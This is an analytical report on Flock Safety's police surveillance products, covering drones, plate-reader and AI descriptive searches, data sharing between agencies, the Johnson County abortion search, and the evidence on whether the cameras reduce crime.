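Flock and the police have a better case for sending drones to 911 calls. Flock claims that its drones arrive in 86 seconds on average, that they get there before officers 78% of the time, and that police can clear one call in five without sending a patrol. Berkeley's police told the city council to expect drones to arrive in about two minutes and 25% of calls to be cleared without a patrol.

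Langley describes a case in the Dallas–Fort Worth area in which a woman at a petrol station called 911 about a man pacing with what she took for a gun. A drone arrived in under a minute, and its camera showed that he was holding a lighter. Langley believes that officers racing to the scene might have killed someone. Nobody can know that, but police do sometimes shoot people after mistaking harmless objects for weapons, and a clear view from the air could prevent it.

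The percentages are less convincing than the story because Flock gives them without the number of flights or the types of call behind them. A department that sends drones mostly to minor complaints will clear more calls than one that sends them to robberies. Some calls would have come to nothing even without a drone. Berkeley's oversight board asked the police for response times by type of call before any launch, which would at least have allowed a comparison.

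EFF's main objection is about the people a drone flies over on its way. Beryl Lipton, an EFF researcher, said in Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* that drones can pass over homes and gardens and in front of windows, where officers can't simply walk. Berkeley's police acknowledge that they might accidentally film back gardens or through windows. Their draft policy bars them from doing so on purpose without a warrant or an emergency.

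Flock replies that its police drones fly only in response to calls for service, and that every flight is logged, open to audit and shown on a public dashboard. The claim about calls for service seems to conflict with Flock's other material, which lists plate alerts and manual launches alongside 911 calls. The sheriff's office in Fulton County, Georgia, uses a Flock drone for jail security and to stop contraband smuggling, according to Axios' *Fulton sheriff's office deploys drone to patrol for contraband* (2026). Private donors to the sheriff's foundation paid for it. Guarding a jail goes beyond answering calls from the public, though it may be a good use of a drone.

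The dashboard lets residents check whether a drone flew over their street, but a flight path alone doesn't show whether the operator zoomed in on a window or who was watching. Langley says most customers publish flight patterns and audit logs, with delays for active investigations, but he conceded on the *All-In* podcast that there is "very little state regulation" and no federal regulation beyond air safety.

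### The turn to drones in December 2026

Flock Safety made drones a larger part of its plans on 2 December 2026, the day it announced the layoffs, and described the change as "refocusing on drones, responsible LPR and community safety". *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company is putting its drone products under one leader, and ABC News reports that the separate Aerodome brand will have its own engineers. These changes to management and branding don't in themselves separate drone video from the rest of Flock's data. A full separation would undercut one of Flock's main selling points, since Fecht praised the system for letting an analyst go from a plate alert to a drone in the same software.

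## How the records are searched

In the simplest search of Flock's records, an officer enters a whole plate number, or the part a witness remembers, and chooses a period and a set of cameras. The software searches the plate reads of the officer's agency and of agencies that share theirs, and returns each matching picture with its time and place. A partial plate brings up more cars, though often not many. If a witness missed one letter and one digit, 260 plates fit (26 × 10), but most of those cars will not have been near the crime.

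Officers can also search by location or look for cars that travel together. The ACLU found several such searches in Flock's marketing. "Convoy Search" finds vehicles that cameras often photograph together, and a multiple-locations search finds vehicles seen at more than one place. Multi-State Insights alerts police when a suspect vehicle has appeared in several states. These tools could help police find a burglary crew that uses two cars, but the ACLU objects that a convoy search also tracks who associates with whom. The search may also wrongly link people, since two strangers who drive to work at the same time every morning can look like a convoy.

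A search by vehicle features needs only a description, such as colour, body type or damage, but it can return far too many results. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* quotes an Elk Grove police operator who sometimes had to look through 6,000 hits for one car and can now get three cars with one click. This is a testimonial on a sales page, so it probably describes a favourable case. If the software leaves the right car off the shorter list, its picture remains among the thousands that nobody looks at any more.

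### FreeForm

FreeForm lets users search for people or vehicles by describing them in ordinary words, and image recognition software picks out the pictures that seem to fit. Flock says it does not use face recognition, so a search for a "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" returns pictures of men dressed like that, without their names. Bloomberg Law reported in August 2025 that privacy advocates called Flock's new AI search for police "abominable". Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) describes the search as returning a few dozen images within seconds.

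A user can also turn a description into a standing alert, and FreeForm then sends a notification for each new match. The description works like a plate number on a hotlist, except that a description such as "blue shirt" can match many people rather than one car.

BGR is about right that FreeForm lets users type a description to search Flock's national network for vehicles, as long as other agencies share their cameras, but its claim that they can search the same network for pedestrians is too broad. According to Flock Safety, person results come from "enabled video feeds", while vehicle results also come from plate readers, which make up most of Flock's cameras. Users can search another organisation's cameras only if they have authorisation and the owner has switched sharing on. The owner may be another police agency, a campus, a business or a neighbouring property. 404 Media's *City Learns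 Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reported that the police system in Dunwoody, Georgia, included cameras that private businesses had bought. Flock offers FreeForm to shops and corporate security teams as well as to police.

404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found from search records that searches for people typically cover fewer cameras than searches for vehicles, which can span many states. Some searches for people still covered many hundreds of cameras. These were not national searches, since even a thousand cameras would be less than 1% of the 120,000 Flock has in the country, but they covered far more video than a police department could have watched by hand.

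The limit to video feeds may also come to exclude fewer cameras. Langley told a Los Angeles television station that Flock's plate readers take only a "static picture" of a car, but 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* reports that the company had repeatedly announced that they can supply video. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, an ACLU paper on police technology companies, also write that plate readers are starting to collect it. If a plate reader's video counts as an enabled feed, FreeForm could search for people on a much larger share of the network. This is an inference from what the two products can do. FreeForm can also search other manufacturers' video, so a city could make its older cameras searchable without replacing them.

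### What officers typed

Police agencies have to release many of their search logs under public records laws, and journalists and campaigners have used the logs to see what officers look for. 404 Media found at least hundreds of searches for people, including a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", a "person on skateboard", and people with tattoos or particular sports shirts. Most of these read like witness descriptions. Some searches also included the person's race or signs of their political affiliation. Police might search for a slogan on a shirt because a witness described it, but the same search near a demonstration would collect pictures of people who hold that opinion.

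Some of the searches in these logs did not come from police. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, an analysis by HaveIBeenFlocked, a site that publishes Flock audit data, found that an organisation called "Flock Intelligence" ran 606 AI searches of the Dunwoody police's camera networks in five months, many of them targeting political expression. The site concludes that the organisation is affiliated with Flock and is not a police department, so counting every political search in Dunwoody's log as police work would overstate how many the police made.

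Other logs show that the stated purpose of a search can be minor. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) reports on 1,200 records in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Loitering may come before a more serious crime, but it often means just standing around.

The worst language comes from plate searches, where EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used terms that stereotype Romani people, including a slur, in hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025. Many of the entries mentioned no suspected crime. Officers typed these terms in the box where Flock asks for a reason or case number, so they probably didn't affect which cars came up, but they are evidence of why the officers ran the searches. A racial description in FreeForm is worse in one respect, because the software uses it to select whose picture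 the officer sees.

BGR reports that Flock has since banned racially charged searches, without giving a date. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* adds that Flock denies anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality. The logs contain racial descriptions typed by officers, so the denial can be accurate only for the period after the ban, or if the software ignored those words. Witnesses often mention race, so a ban may keep officers from searching with a witness's full description. But software that sorts passers-by by apparent race would make many mistakes, and most of the people it wrongly picked out would share the suspect's race.

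Filters are also better at blocking particular words than at detecting a user's intent. A filter that rejects the name of a religion can still accept "headscarf", which is an ordinary item of clothing and the kind of detail FreeForm is designed to find. An officer who can no longer enter a slur as the reason for a plate search can run the same search with a blander reason.

### Flock911, FlockOS and Nova

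Flock911 puts an emergency call's audio, location and transcript next to plate reads, video and sound from nearby Flock devices. Officers can hear the caller's own words instead of a dispatcher's summary, which may help when the caller is vague or panicking. Flock's system therefore also handles the voices of callers, who may have said a good deal about their health or family.

FlockOS shows a department's plate alerts, video, sound and drone feeds on one screen without anyone having to run a search first. The screen is often in a real-time crime centre, an office from which analysts direct officers on the street. BGR found a police major's account of using it on Flock's website: "we watched the vehicles enter through LPR, tracked them across the city". He added that officers were in place before the suspects got out of their cars.

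The same screen can show people whom police don't suspect of anything. In a webinar, Flock's director of market management, Caity Peak, taught police how to monitor the No Kings protests against the Trump administration, parades, bike races and fireworks shows. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* reports that the method combined Flock's products with the police's own databases. Police have a legitimate reason to watch a large crowd, because they have to manage traffic and respond if someone gets hurt. But after a protest ends, officers can search the records they made there for other reasons until the system deletes them.

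Police use Nova to find out about the people connected to a record. An officer might start with a 911 call or a plate. Nova then searches the department's case files and dispatch records, plate reads, jail systems, public records and open sources such as social media, and combines the results. Police already had most of this information or could look it up, but without Nova an officer would have to search several systems separately, which takes enough time to discourage searches made out of idle curiosity.

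Flock originally planned to add a tool for identifying people from license plate reader (LPR) data. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* drew on leaked slides, internal chats and audio from a company meeting, which described using people-lookup tools, data brokers and data breaches to "jump from LPR to person", and from there to others connected by marriage or other ties. Data brokers compile and sell personal information. Breached data is information that hackers stole, such as customers' addresses and phone numbers, so police would have been searching stolen information without a warrant.

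Flock dropped the breached data after 404 Media's report, but Stanley and Yu wrote in June 2026 that the company was still planning to connect its system to commercial brokers that offer people lookup. They also note that Flock now sells its own records management system, the software police departments use to keep case files. A department that buys it would have its plate reads and case files with the same company.

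### OS Investigate

In August 2026, Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron of Wired described a Flock tool with a wider reach than any of these, first called Nightshift and now OS Investigate. They reconstructed it from files that Flock's login pages had exposed, including its search forms and ready-made prompts (written instructions for an AI system). The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* gives the details.

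An officer can enter a plate and ask which vehicles were seen near it. Of the prompts that Wired examined, 19 look for patterns, and 14 of these require no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and OS Investigate returns the people or vehicles that fit. It can draw on plate reads, case files, arrest records, dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Given a plate, it can also show who is connected with the car, where they live, who their relatives are and how to reach them by phone or online.

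One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. A shoplifting crew would match, but so would a courier, a sales representative or an ordinary shopper. Another prompt calls for a list of people arrested more than twice in two years, a map of their homes and a detailed "workup" on three of them.

A third looks for likely witnesses by finding the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* also gives finding a witness as a possible use. This is probably the most defensible of the three, because police have long knocked on doors to find witnesses, but the tool would still look up people simply because they are often around. A department on Flock's new seven-day default would have data for only half of the 14 days.

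Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, told Wired that officers could use the tool to fish for crimes. He argued that asking an AI system whether it sees any criminal patterns will produce a different result from telling it to find some. This seems right, and the ready-made prompts make the problem more serious, because the same leading question could be run on the data of every department that uses the tool.

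Flock replied that OS Investigate is separate from the plate reader product and still in development with a small group of police partners, and that its features may change. It did not dispute the features Wired described. The code is limited evidence because it doesn't show the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, which might refuse some of these requests. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reported in September that the interface warns of possible mistakes. It isn't known how often the tool's leads are right.

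### From a description to a name

An invented case shows how the tools could work together. A witness sees a man in a green jacket leave a burgled shop and drive off in a blue hatchback with a roof rack and a cracked tail light, but nobody gets the plate number.

| Tool | What it could add | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-feature search | Pictures of blue hatchbacks near the shop, one of them with a cracked tail light and a readable plate | Documented |
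| Plate search | The same car's other passes, with times and places | Documented |
| FreeForm | Video of men in green jackets nearby, if a connected video camera covers the area | The search is documented; that one of the men is the driver is the officer's inference |
| Flock911 | The witness's call and transcript beside nearby plate reads and video | The display is documented; an automatic search based on the caller's words is inferred |
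| FlockOS | An alert the next time the car passes a camera, and live video from a drone | Each feature is documented; using them in this order is inferred |
| Nova | Earlier police reports, dispatch records and jail records connected to the car or its owner | The data sources are documented; the route from plate to owner to records is inferred |
| OS Investigate | Other cars seen near similar burglaries, with names, relatives and phone numbers | Wired found prompts of this general kind; this particular search and its results are inferred |

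The tools in the later rows depend on the officer choosing the right hatchback. If the officer chooses the wrong one, those tools will produce an equally detailed file on someone who had nothing to do with the burglary.

In a case like this, the first two searches could be enough to find the car, and police can look up its registered owner without Nova. The more powerful products mainly save time and find connections that the officer didn't know to look for.

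### Does Flock track people?

BGR quotes Flock as saying that its system "cannot" be used to "track people or vehicles over time". Flock lost a contract in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, in April 2026 because of a similar assurance.

On Tuesday 21 April the city's council considered whether to keep its Flock cameras for another year. Brad Spanbauer, a council member, asked whether the system created a heat map, which shows the cameras a vehicle passes most often. Fox 96.9 reported that the question was about multiple images of one specific vehicle, and that Flock's representative replied, "no, that is not available". The council voted 5 to 2 to approve the contract.

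The next morning, police staff told their chief, Dean Smith, that the system did create heat maps, and he confirmed it himself. That evening he told the council he could no longer recommend Flock, and the council voted 7–0 to rescind the contract, Duke FM reported. Joseph Stephenson, a council member who changed his vote, said in NBC 26's *Oshkosh rescinds Flock Safety contract after heatmap tracking concerns* that many members had thought the system could do less than it does.

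Before the second vote, Flock said activists had "misinterpreted and weaponized" its statements, according to the local radio station WHBY. It later conceded that the system produces a heat map, covering up to a month, of where "point-in-time images have been captured of a vehicle". The company called the matter "one small misconception" and complained that it had been given no chance to explain.

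*Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils* (Marlow and Stanley, 2026) identifies the representative as Flock's chief information security officer and calls his answer a lie. The answer was false, but it was a lie only if he knew that. Oshkosh's police chief had recommended the contract without knowing about the feature, so it was evidently possible to work with Flock and miss it. A senior Flock executive had much less excuse for not knowing, and he could have said he would check.

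An investigation by InvestigateTV and Atlanta News First found that Flock's own instructors taught police in training videos to follow suspects "from location to location to location", as quoted in KWQC's *Flock says its cameras don't track people. Its training videos say otherwise* (2026). In one example, investigators traced a journey across state lines into Kentucky. According to Guessing Headlights' *Investigators Say Flock's Own Training Videos Contradicts Its Claim*, Flock again argued that each camera captures a moment in time and does not provide continuous surveillance.

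A company could compile a file in advance for each car, listing where it has been, or it could store separate plate reads and put them in order when an officer enters a plate. Flock describes the second arrangement, and the Oshkosh heat map is compatible with it. But every read includes the plate, time and place, so a single search can assemble a car's history.

This difference gives some protection to drivers nobody has looked up. No officer can come across a finished list of their journeys by accident, and anyone who assembles one leaves an entry in the audit log. Once an officer looks a driver up, the difference no longer protects them, because the search produces the same list.

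Flock is also right that the list has gaps, because its plate readers don't record where a car is between cameras, as a GPS tracker would. In the Brown University case, roughly one sighting a day was enough to find the suspect. In an area with more cameras, the same method would show much more about a driver's habits.

Some of Flock's products don't require an officer to enter a plate. Multi-State Insights has to compare reads from different states to send its alerts about "suspect vehicles", though that term may mean only cars that police have already flagged. OS Investigate would go further, starting with a pattern and finding the drivers who fit it. Wired reports that this tool searches vehicle scans. Flock says it is separate from the company's plate reader product, which may be true in the sense that the two are sold separately.

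Flock's denial has a different weakness with people on foot, because cameras placed close together can film the same person one after another. Flock's Condor video camera followed an InvestigateTV reporter as he changed direction on a trail in Georgia. Flock argued that this isn't tracking a person's movements in the broader sense, and one camera does lose sight of people who walk out of its range. But in 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*, reporters watched a Condor follow a man on rollerblades along a path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and saw him minutes later on another camera farther down. They had to recognise him themselves. A FreeForm search for a man on rollerblades might have found him on both cameras, though nobody tested this.

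Flock's system lets police track vehicles over time, in the ordinary sense of the word, and people to a more limited extent. Police can use it to find out where somebody has been, which is probably what a council member who asks about tracking wants to know. Flock's narrower claims, that it doesn't follow every car continuously and that each picture records one moment, can still be true.

IPVM, the research firm that tested Flock's camera in 2021, thinks the company should acknowledge that catching criminals through mass plate reading requires recording everyone. Its article *The Growing Surveillance Network in the USA* notes that Flock's own legal officer has explained how the tracking works, and that Flock can document real successes in catching criminals. It argues that Flock could honestly defend mass plate reading as a trade-off, and then debate whether the safeguards are good enough.

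## How police agencies share plate reads

When an officer searches Flock's records, the department's own cameras are often a small part of the search. Access to other agencies' cameras depends on the settings those agencies have chosen, according to researchers at the University of Washington (2025). A town with ten cameras may be able to search tens of thousands if it has joined National Lookup.

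### The settings

Langley described the sharing options in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). Each agency has an administrator who chooses among them and can stop sharing at any time.

| Setting | What the administrator switches on | Is access mutual? | What other agencies can search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No | Nothing |
| One-to-one | Access for one named agency | Not necessarily, since each agency opens its own cameras | Plate reads from the shared cameras |
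| Radius or statewide | Access for all agencies within a set distance, such as 10 miles, or in the same state | Unclear from Flock's description | Plate reads from the shared cameras |
| National Lookup | Membership of a pool of agencies across the country | Usually, with exceptions | The pool's reads of one complete plate |

According to Langley, National Lookup accepts only complete plate numbers. An officer who knows only that a suspect drove a blue hatchback with a roof rack can't search every enrolled agency's plate reads for that description. FreeForm searches would reach only cameras that agencies share in one of the other ways. This rule makes it harder to search nationwide for unidentified suspects, but it doesn't protect someone whose plate the police already know.

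People generally describe the national network as reciprocal, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Sharing is Caring?*. If so, an agency must share its own plate reads to search everyone else's. This would give even departments with little interest in helping distant police a strong reason to enrol.

An agency can also share data with many others without National Lookup. More than 200 local agencies in Texas have data-sharing agreements with the Department of Public Safety, the state police, according to *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (Shaw, 2026).

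The settings control access through the software, but an officer can still ask a colleague elsewhere to run a search, so a department that has switched off all sharing may still be passing on plate reads by phone. Such requests are common. Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) describes a survey in which more than three in four police customers said they helped neighbouring departments with Flock information at least monthly, and one in five said they did so daily. Most of this is presumably ordinary police cooperation. But in August 2026 the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees over misuse of the system. The accusations included letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026).

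Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who was looking into the company, that 75% of its police customers had joined National Lookup. Stanley reported this in October 2025, and Flock doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. At that rate, about 3,400 of the 4,500 police agencies that Flock counted in January 2026 would be members. The share may have fallen since, because some cities have left the pool or dropped Flock. Still, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported in August that some searches cover more than 7,000 networks, each of which is one customer's set of cameras.

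### The Johnson County search

On 9 May 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman's car. By his own account, he looked up her address in TLO, a commercial database of personal information, identified her car and entered its plate in Flock. He gave "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason for the search.

EFF obtained logs showing that he searched twice. The first search went back one week and covered 1,295 networks with 17,684 cameras. The second went back a month and covered 6,809 networks with 83,345 cameras, including some in Illinois and Washington, where state law protects access to abortion. Her car turned up in Dallas.

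The sergeant could make the search almost five times as large without asking anyone. The agencies that owned the extra cameras had already given permission when they set their sharing options, so they had no chance to consider this case.

The networks also outnumber the police agencies that were Flock customers. Some agencies may have more than one network, or some networks may belong to businesses and associations that share their cameras with police.

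After 404 Media reported the search, Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family had feared she would bleed to death and that his deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock repeated this version. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Langley called the coverage "purposefully misleading" and wrote that the woman was never under criminal investigation. He told Forbes the case was an example of "everything's working as it should be".

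The sheriff's office's own documents contradict much of this account. EFF obtained a sworn affidavit in which the lead detective described the case as a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". Nobody called the sheriff until more than two weeks after the abortion. The caller was the woman's partner, who gave deputies photographs, the envelope the pills came in and the instructions for taking them. Investigators then asked the district attorney's office whether they could charge the woman, and the office told them that state law did not allow it.

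A week after the search, she came to the sheriff's office to report that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. Deputies interviewed her about the abortion and read her text messages before they learned why she had come. Prosecutors later charged him in connection with the assault.

The best evidence for the sheriff's version is a report by the sergeant who ran the searches. He wrote that officers had told him about a large amount of blood and that he worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. But he wrote this on 5 June, almost a month after the search and several days after the story became national news. The detective's affidavit doesn't mention blood. The sergeant doesn't explain why he typed what he did, and his report, too, is labelled "death investigation". According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, the office used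 an AI tool to help write a report on the case, partly to summarise a discussion of "the legal implications of the situation".

Flock claimed there was no criminal investigation, but the office had opened a death investigation, collected evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors about charging her. The sergeant may also really have been worried about her. A different officer wrote the affidavit, so it can't establish what the sergeant was thinking.

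Flock also said it had audited every search in its system and found no credible case of police using it to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare. It had evidently accepted the sheriff's explanation in this case. An audit that relies on an agency's own explanation of its searches will rarely find abuse by that agency.

In August 2026 Langley apologised for cases in which officers abused the system, according to CBS News' *Flock CEO apologizes for cases where surveillance technology was abused* (2026). He also announced that customers could choose which types of offence outside agencies may search their data for. But in September Flock's website still carried his statement on Johnson County, with the sheriff's version unchanged. The new control might not have blocked the Johnson County search if the sergeant had entered it as a missing-person case.

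### What the search logs show

Flock keeps a permanent record of each search in the audit log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. The sergeant's entry should therefore have appeared in thousands of logs across the country, and any of those agencies could have read the word "abortion" and asked about it. Outsiders who obtain a single department's log can also see what police in other states were searching for.

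Through public records requests, EFF obtained records of over 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025, or about ten searches a day per agency. EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025) found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks nationwide even when they have no reason to think the car has left the region. Langley describes National Lookup as a tool built for far-reaching crimes such as trafficking, and for missing persons. But many officers seem to search nationwide because it takes no more effort than a local search.

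The study is better known for finding that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, including the Hands Off protests in April 2025 and the No Kings protests in June and October. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 of these searches, which coincided with a protest against deportation raids, one in support of the pro-Palestinian activist Mahmoud Khalil, and a No Kings march. Officers often gave "protest" as the only reason for a search.

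EFF concedes that some of these searches may have concerned real crimes, such as property damage or a fight between opposing groups. Even 900 searches would be fewer than one in 13,000 of the total. But the true number is probably higher, because EFF could count only the searches whose stated reason showed a link to a protest. It would have missed a search for a protester's car if the officer had entered "investigation" as the reason.

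Outside agencies searched data on Virginia's drivers over 7 million times in 12 months, or about 19,000 times a day, according to a count by WHRO's journalism centre that Stanley cites. Several police departments had given assurances to the contrary. About 3,000 of the searches were related to immigration.

The 7 million figure is a poor guide to how often police were interested in someone in Virginia. An officer in Ohio who searches the whole country for a stolen car also searches Virginia, whether or not the car has ever been there. If the reporters added up the logs of several departments, the same query could also count more than once. Still, a local department could supervise little of this searching, because nobody can check that many searches by hand and most came from officers over whom Virginia's police chiefs have no authority.

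Some agencies that searched plate reads had no Flock cameras of their own to share. Markovich (2026) examined Arizona agencies' searches for the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting in *Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock's National Database Through No-Cost Deals*. She used about four years of audit logs compiled by the website Have I Been Flocked and checked whether each Arizona agency in them had a camera contract. Eight had none, and they had run more than 110,000 searches. This is probably a large undercount, because the website has logs from only a fraction of Flock's users.

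Phoenix police ran more than 100,000 of these searches. The city's police chief had signed a free agreement with Flock in June 2021, although the department already had cameras and a national search tool from Motorola Solutions, a competitor. An estimated 200 or more officers used the access. The agreement never went before the city council, so the usual public debate over buying cameras did not happen. Lauren Kuby, a state senator, called such deals a "massive loophole".

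Flock had approached some of the agencies and offered them free access, while others got access through another agency. Markovich doesn't say what Flock stood to gain, but free access would be a good way to win future customers, and every extra agency makes the network look more useful. The arrangement is worse for a city that joined National Lookup expecting a fair exchange, because it was giving camera access to departments that had no cameras to share in return.

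Phoenix let its agreement expire in the summer of 2026 but continued to search Flock data for months afterward. A city spokesperson said Flock had been slow to remove the department's access but has since done so. Flock's customers may own their data, but in this case Flock decided when an outside agency lost access to it.

### Cities that shared more than they knew

Flock says each customer has "sole authority" over sharing, but several cities discovered that outsiders had been searching their cameras.

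*Documented Misuse*, on fuckflock.pages.dev, reports that federal agencies had access to a camera at one junction in Mountain View, California, from August to November 2024. The city had not consented, and someone had turned on the National Lookup setting without telling it. The site is hostile to Flock, but its account fits what happened elsewhere in the state. Santa Cruz was among several California cities that found their data in the national network, although state law forbids sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Santa Cruz ended its contract in January 2026, less than two years after it began.

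One police chief said he hadn't known that his department had joined a nationwide lookup, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS also quotes a warning that some platforms share data broadly by default. If nobody at a department changes that setting, its data is shared broadly without anyone there having chosen to do so.

Flock conceded part of the problem on 3 February 2026, in an email that the city of Palo Alto published. Flock Safety (2026) told its Californian police customers that "out-of-state sharing occurred in some communities in California" before recent upgrades, and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped them comply with the law. It listed these changes to sharing:

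- In March 2025, Flock switched off National Lookup for all Californian agencies.
- In June 2025, it blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up new sharing with Californian ones.
- In the same month it reviewed existing settings and, with the customers' consent, ended the remaining one-to-one sharing with agencies in other states.

According to the email, agencies in California can no longer share plate reads with out-of-state or federal agencies, "either deliberately or by mistake", so until 2025 they could share them by mistake. It is unclear from the email who switched on National Lookup in cities that never wanted it. If local administrators did it without understanding the setting, the design and the training were at fault. If Flock did it, as the account of Mountain View implies, the customer did not control the sharing.

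The timing of the admission also counts against Flock. In his June 2025 statement, Langley said the company had disabled National Lookup in states such as California "to make compliance easier". He didn't say that the feature had been active there until three months earlier, or that data had gone to other states.

Flock also ended out-of-state sharing in Virginia and removed federal agencies from statewide and national searches in August 2025, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE*. A new count of outside searches in Virginia should therefore be far below 7 million.

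Cities can also restrict their own sharing settings. In late 2025, the police in Flagstaff, Arizona, left the national and statewide lookups and shared only with two local agencies. The change did not satisfy residents, and the council voted to end the contract. Mayor Becky Daggett had at first hoped to keep the cameras with more safeguards, but she came to think the community had lost trust in Flock.

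One-to-one sharing has grown as states restrict wider kinds of sharing. Based on audit logs, H.C. van Pelt suspects that agencies are building a "shadow network" to get around the law (*Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*). That may be right, but one-to-one sharing would also grow if the laws were working as intended and agencies were choosing their partners individually. The two are hard to tell apart from the number of shares alone, which doesn't show whether an agency considered each partner or just ticked several hundred boxes.

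Residents often can't check how their own police share plate reads. Have I Been Flocked's *Footage Sharing Network* estimates that fewer than one in five of Flock's government customers have a transparency portal, and only some of those portals list the agency's sharing partners.

### What police gain from sharing

The main police argument for sharing plate reads is that a driver can leave a small town in five minutes, and a department that can search only its own cameras will then lose the car. It's a good argument. After the Brown University shooting in Rhode Island, plate readers helped police find the suspect's body at a storage facility in New Hampshire. They also helped police track down a former North Carolina officer who, the authorities said, planned a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana. A grand jury later declined to charge him, but police who learn of such a threat have good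 reason to look for the car in more than one state.

The FBI's hotlist covers the whole country, so a car stolen in Ohio can trigger an alert in Texas even if neither department shares any plate reads. This weakens the case for sharing reads to find stolen cars. Sharing mainly helps police see where a car has already been. That can be valuable when a person is missing, because an alert works only after police enter the plate, while older records can show which way the person was heading.

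Old records can also show police more than they were looking for. In April 2025, deputies in Brown County, Wisconsin, used Flock to locate Edward Abrams-Phillips, who had an outstanding warrant. The same search showed repeated trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. The deputies cited those trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, as grounds for searching his car. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, which reports the case, accepts that using the cameras to find him was reasonable but objects to treating legal travel as evidence of a crime.

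Flock claims that its technology supported more than 1 million investigations and incidents in 2025, based on a survey of nearly 700 police customers. Agencies that tracked results gave counts, while the others estimated the percentage of solved cases in which Flock had helped. Flock weighted the answers by FBI crime data and estimated that it had helped in about 20% of solved cases. It calculated the total by estimating its customers' share of national crime, applying the 20%, and adding help to neighbouring departments, drone flights and unsolved cases in which police had used the system.

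Flock calls the results "directional estimates", which may still overstate their reliability. A case can count if police ran a search, even if the search made no difference. About one in seven of Flock's police customers responded, and departments that like the product were probably more willing to fill in Flock's survey. Flock checked that respondents resembled its other customers in population size, but that doesn't show how much they liked the product. The same survey produced an estimate of 10,000 missing people located in a year, with a range of 8,000 to 19,600, though some of those people would have turned up without a camera.

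Two academics oversaw an earlier study, written by Flock employees, that credited the company with helping to solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of them, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he would have done things "much differently", according to 404 Media's *Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*. He had come to think that police records were too varied and incomplete to produce meaningful statistics on Flock.

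The best independent evidence is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, who summarised it in City Journal. They took 216 agencies that had switched on their first Flock camera at different times and compared them with about 1,800 agencies of similar size. They found that:

- vehicle thefts fell by about 11% in the first year, relative to the comparison group, while other property crime did not fall to a similar extent;
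- the share of vehicle thefts that police solved by arrest rose by about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras went live;
- police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, though the cars they did recover came back about six hours sooner.

Flock supplied the installation dates but did not pay for the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026). The fall in car thefts is encouraging, and a general drop in crime is an unlikely explanation because the rate of other property crime was stable. But a campaign against car theft could also explain the fall. Mourtgos and Adams note that departments often buy cameras as part of such a campaign, which might reduce car theft but not burglary even without cameras. Flock adds that the effect was largest where theft had been worst. Cameras may help most in those places, or some towns may have bought them after an unusually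 bad year and would have improved anyway.

Older research is less favourable. The Reason Foundation, which wants police to get a warrant for most searches of past plate reads, reviewed it in detail. A 2019 study of fixed cameras in Charlotte, North Carolina, at first seemed to show that police solved more car thefts and robberies, but the improvement was indistinguishable from chance once the researchers accounted for differences between cases. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car thefts and property crime fell after the camera network grew, but the city had started another crime programme in the same month.

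Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026) found that the share of crimes police solved in Atlanta, Flock's home city, had not meaningfully increased despite an eightfold rise in the number of cameras connected to the city's surveillance programme. From late 2020 to mid-2026, police solved 1,382 of 19,841 reported vehicle thefts, or 7%, according to figures in Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. The rate was higher in 2025, at 10.2%. This is a single city with no comparison group, most of the connected cameras are not Flock plate readers, and the cameras may have prevented a worse result. But if they solved crimes on the scale that Flock's survey suggests, one would expect some sign of it in Atlanta's figures.

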